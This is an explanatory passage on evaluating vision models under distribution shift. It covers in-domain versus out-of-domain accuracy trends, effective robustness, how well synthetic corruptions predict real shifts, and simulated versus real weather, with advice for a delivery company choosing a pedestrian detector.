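The linear trend disappears in the tumour task from WILDS. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy at the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95% at a new one. Averaging ten training runs of each model did not remove the spread. It may arise partly because squares from the same slide look alike, so the test contains fewer independent images than its size suggests. For animals at new camera traps, in-domain performance explained 88% of the variation in out-of-domain performance among pretrained models, but only 54% among models trained from scratch.

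The relation can even reverse, as Teney and colleagues show on the tumour task in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022). They took ten networks that differed only in their random seed and retrained the last layer of each for one to ten passes through the training data, using ten new seeds for each number of passes, which produced 1,000 classifiers. For nearly every network, longer retraining went with slightly higher accuracy at the familiar hospitals and lower accuracy at the new one.

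Earlier studies could easily have missed this trade-off. When Teney and colleagues plotted only the classifiers trained for ten passes, with all ten networks on one chart, the points formed a vertical line and the trade-off was no longer visible. They found inverse patterns, to varying extents, in four of five other datasets.

The in-domain differences between these ordinary classifiers were small. The pattern became obvious only when the researchers added classifiers deliberately trained to rely on different features, and few companies would install such classifiers. But developers commonly use in-domain accuracy to decide when to stop training, and on the tumour task that rule would have favoured the classifiers that did worse at the new hospital. The delivery company can guard against this by saving several versions during training and comparing them on data from a town reserved for choosing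 models.

Wrong labels are another possible cause. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) shows that when models memorise mislabelled examples and the data contain many irrelevant features, the correlation can become nearly inverse. Larger models can make this effect worse.

Salaudeen and colleagues (2025) argue that if models' accuracy in the new domain rises in a tidy line with their accuracy in the training domain, the benchmark may be poorly specified for testing whether models rely on spurious features. These are clues, such as pale paving, that accompany the right answer in training but may not do so elsewhere. If the new domain had made such a clue misleading, the models that relied on it most should have dropped below the others.

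*Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) describes DomainBed's coloured digits, which have three domains. Colour is a good clue to the label in two of them, and the clue is reversed in the third. Standard methods do well in the first two and fail in the reversed one. Adding a training domain with the usual link between colour and label hardly helps, but adding one with the reversed link brings the worst result close to the rest. An evaluator who had held out only a domain with the usual link would have missed the failure.

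This argument is good, but it covers only one purpose of a benchmark. If the company's next ten towns all have pale paving, a reserved town with pale paving still gives a fair estimate of the miss rate there, even if the points fall close to a line. Scattered points don't prove that a benchmark is good, because a small or repetitive test set also scatters them. In practice, the company should reserve at least one town where a suspected clue is missing or reversed, which here means the harbour.

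### Calculating effective robustness

A detector that does well in the harbour may cope especially well with new places, or it may just be a good detector. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) introduces a measure called effective robustness to distinguish the two. It is a model's accuracy under the shift minus the accuracy the line predicts for it.

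Suppose one ordinary detector finds 80% of pedestrians in the familiar cities and 70% in the harbour, and another finds 90% and 84%. The first finds 4 pedestrians for each one it misses in the cities and 2.33 in the harbour. For the second, these odds are 9 and 5.25. In both cases, the harbour odds are 0.583 times the city odds. This constant ratio gives a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and Taori and colleagues fitted this kind of line to 78 ordinary models.

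The company then trains two new detectors:

| | Found in cities | City odds | Expected harbour odds | Expected in harbour | Found in harbour | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector C | 85% | 5.67 | 3.31 | 76.8% | 80% | +3.2 points |
| Detector D | 92% | 11.5 | 6.71 | 87.0% | 86% | −1.0 points |

C performs better in the harbour than its results in the cities would predict. But the company should install D, because D detects more people in both places. Effective robustness helps researchers judge a training method, but it can mislead someone who only wants the safest detector.

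Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, which is how much a method changes a given model's accuracy on the shifted data. Networks trained to resist adversarial attacks had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points on difficult video frames. Their average relative robustness was −8.5 points, so on average they did worse on those frames than the same type of network without the special training.

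### Two studies with opposite conclusions

Taori and colleagues compared 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions to find out whether robustness to altered images carries over to unaltered ones. The correlation between effective robustness on simulated corruptions and on ImageNetV2 was only 0.24, and the correlation between adversarial attacks and ImageNetV2 was −0.05. They concluded that robustness often transfers little or not at all. Only training on much larger and more varied datasets helped with several real shifts, and it did not help consistently. In the best case, it reduced the drop in accuracy on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 percentage points.

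Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, disagreed. They collected 1,000 blurry photographs from the web and 30,000 "renditions" of familiar objects, such as paintings, toys and embroidery. They tested ways of altering training images, including AugMix and their own DeepAugment. AugMix layers simple changes such as shifts and colour effects, while DeepAugment passes images through a deliberately damaged network. Neither method uses the corruptions in ImageNet-C. The table gives error rates for ResNet-50.

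| Test images | Normal training | With DeepAugment and AugMix |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated blur | 65% | 45% |
| Real blurry photographs | 58.7% | 51.7% |
| Renditions | 63.9% | 53.2% |

Simulated blur ranked the training methods in roughly the same order as real blur. Across the nine versions of ResNet-50 in the study, errors on the two had a correlation of 0.88. But a gain of 20 points on simulated blur shrank to 7 points on real blur.

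The same methods barely helped when the photographs came from a different country. Hendrycks and colleagues trained networks to recognise types of shop from street photographs taken in North America. The error rate was 27.2% on new photographs of the same kind, 28.6% on photographs taken with an older camera and 56.7% on photographs from France. AugMix, the best of the methods tested, reduced the error rate on the French photographs only to 55.4%.

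The two studies are easier to reconcile than their conclusions suggest. Taori and colleagues later tested the same ResNet-50, trained with DeepAugment and AugMix, and found effective robustness of 14.2 points on ImageNet-C, 10.2 on renditions and −0.1 on ImageNetV2. The model and the measure are the same, so the difference must come from the shifts. Renditions and blur alter an object's texture, as these training methods do. ImageNetV2 contains ordinary photographs that differ from ImageNet's original ones mainly in how workers selected them.

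Other results from Taori and colleagues also fit this explanation. Robustness to simulated corruptions correlated at only 0.06 with robustness on ObjectNet, but at 0.50 and 0.60 with robustness on two sets of video frames. Video frames often contain motion blur and compression, both of which ImageNet-C imitates.

The correlation also depends on how robustness is measured. In *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) found that robustness on ImageNetV2 correlated with robustness on two existing corruption benchmarks, at 0.86 for ImageNet-C and 0.92 for ImageNet-P. For most of these comparisons they measured robustness as the plain drop in accuracy, without subtracting the drop the line predicts. More accurate models tend to lose less on both kinds of test, which raises the correlation. The models in the study range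 from a small ResNet-18 to a network trained on Instagram photographs, whose accuracies Taori and colleagues measured at 70% and 84%, although Laugros and colleagues describe their models as comparable in accuracy.

### Training images that resemble the test

Excluding the exact test effects from training is not enough to make a test fair. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) give a simple example in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*. Overlaying several shifted copies of a picture produces an effect much like motion blur. A network trained on such pictures does better on motion blur, even if motion blur itself was excluded from its training.

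They measured the resemblance by comparing how each effect changes a network's internal description of an image. They trained networks with 512 combinations of simple alterations and, for each corruption, measured how close the nearest training alteration was. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, networks with a closer match tended to make fewer errors, with rank correlations above 0.6.

Mintun and colleagues then built a new benchmark from ten corruptions unlike those in ImageNet-C, with severities that made it about equally hard for an ordinary network. These are the error rates for ResNet-50:

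| Training | ImageNet-C | New corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% |
| Patches of noise | 49.3% | 56.6% |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% |

Training with patches of noise reduced error by 8.8 points on the original corruptions but by only 1.1 points on the new ones. Combining DeepAugment and AugMix reduced error by 17.1 and 9.4 points respectively, so more than half of that gain was general. Five models whose robustness came mainly from other sources showed no consistent loss on the new corruptions, which suggests that these are not simply harder. Mintun and colleagues suggest that resemblance between training augmentations and test corruptions could also explain the dispute over real shifts. They did not test this on real images, but the results for DeepAugment and AugMix on renditions and ImageNetV2 are consistent with this explanation.

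Benchmark designers can also choose corruptions by how well they predict performance under real shifts. Laugros and colleagues started with 40 candidates, measured how far training on one helped with each of the others, and used this to sort them into six groups, such as blurs, lighting changes and colour distortions. Results on benchmarks with three corruptions from every group had an average correlation of 0.75 with results on five sets of real images, compared with 0.65 and 0.70 for the two existing benchmarks. Benchmarks with only six corruptions averaged 0.72 when the corruptions came from all six groups and 0.67 when they came from two.

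These improvements are modest, and on ImageNetV2 both existing benchmarks did better than the new ones. The advice to cover different kinds of damage is still sensible, as long as testers don't rely on names to tell which kinds differ. In *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for counting people in crowds, lens flare and haze had almost the same effect on the models compared (a correlation of 0.94), although they belong to different families.

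### Simulated weather against real weather

None of the real images in these ImageNet studies were collected to represent fog, rain or mud, so the studies don't show whether the delivery company can trust its simulated weather. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) distinguishes two ways to check a simulation. One compares its physical or statistical properties with those of real weather, and the other compares how a system performs in simulated and real weather. *CrowdCC* uses the first, requiring its simulated rain and snow to stay within the range of real photographs on two measures of appearance each. The paper acknowledges that this doesn't show that models would rank the same way in real weather.

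In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) compared how segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes scored on simulated corruptions, at severity 3 of 5, and on real images from ACDC.

| Simulated effect | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 corruptions | All ACDC images | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
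| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

The researchers conclude from the average that nobody needs to record images with distribution shifts, but their own figures for fog and night contradict this. With a correlation of 0.35, the simulated fog score explains only about 12% of the variation in the real one. The comparison also uses raw scores, and a better network tends to score higher on everything, so the correlations would probably have been lower if the researchers had allowed for performance in clear weather.

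The poor result for fog applies only to ImageNet-C's fog, which does not vary with distance. The brightness effect lightens pictures, so it was unlikely to imitate night. Effects that vary with distance may do better. Thomas, Agnihotri and Keuper (2026) tested this in *Failure or Drift?* for systems that work out a camera's position, comparing two neural systems, DPVO and DROID-SLAM. With simple image effects, DPVO had the smaller error in 30 of 43 tests. With effects that use distance or other physical structure, DROID-SLAM had the smaller error in all 33. A company could therefore choose a different system depending on which kind of simulation it used.

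They then compared real drives with combined effects, such as rain plus altered contrast. The table shows which system had the smaller position error, and by how much.

| Real condition | In the simulation | On the real drive |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | DROID-SLAM by 18.0 m | DROID-SLAM by 16.4 m |
| Winter (simulated as fog) | DROID-SLAM by 2.3 m | DROID-SLAM by 5.2 m |
| Evening (simulated with brightness and contrast) | DROID-SLAM by 5.5 m | DPVO by 10.9 m |

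The simulation correctly predicted the better system in two of three conditions, but random guessing would do at least that well half the time. Each condition had only one real drive, on a different route from the simulated ones, and which system did better in clear conditions varied by route. The reversal between simple and physically based effects is much stronger evidence than the agreement with real drives.

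A simulation can also be too hard or too easy. *Rain Beyond Streaks* (2026) compares the scores of three segmentation networks on images from several rain simulators with their scores on real rain from ACDC. One simulator lowered scores far more than real rain did, because its streaks were unrealistically extreme. Two others left scores close to those in clear weather. The delivery company could pass or fail the same detector depending on which simulator it used.

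The closest evidence on mud on the lens comes from Valeo, whose artificial dirt looked real to people but was a poor substitute for real dirt in training. This is a reason not to judge simulated dirt by how real it looks, though it doesn't settle whether artificial dirt ranks pedestrian detectors correctly.

### Choosing one or two tests

If the company can run only one test beyond its in-domain set, it should record real images in several reserved towns, in whatever bad weather occurs there, with the vehicle's own camera. These images give a miss rate without assuming that simulated fog is realistic or that out-of-domain scores follow a linear trend with in-domain scores. The in-domain test can first eliminate clearly weaker versions, since large differences in quality usually persist on out-of-domain data, but it shouldn't decide between versions that are nearly tied.

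If the vehicle will stay in the three training cities, testing in new towns matters less, and the company should spend the money on recordings made in those cities in fog, on wet nights and through dirty lenses.

A simulated fog test is a good second choice because it covers visibilities too rare to record. The fog should get thicker with distance, and the company should check that the developers haven't trained on anything resembling it. The company also needs a few real foggy images to calibrate the test. Suppose a detector misses 17% of pedestrians in simulated fog with 100 metres of visibility and 25% in real fog of the same density, at similar distances. The simulation then understates the miss rate by about 8 percentage points at that density, and the gap at 50 metres could be larger. The company can still use the simulated curve to see where performance starts to collapse, but it should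 set the vehicle to stop well before visibility falls that low.
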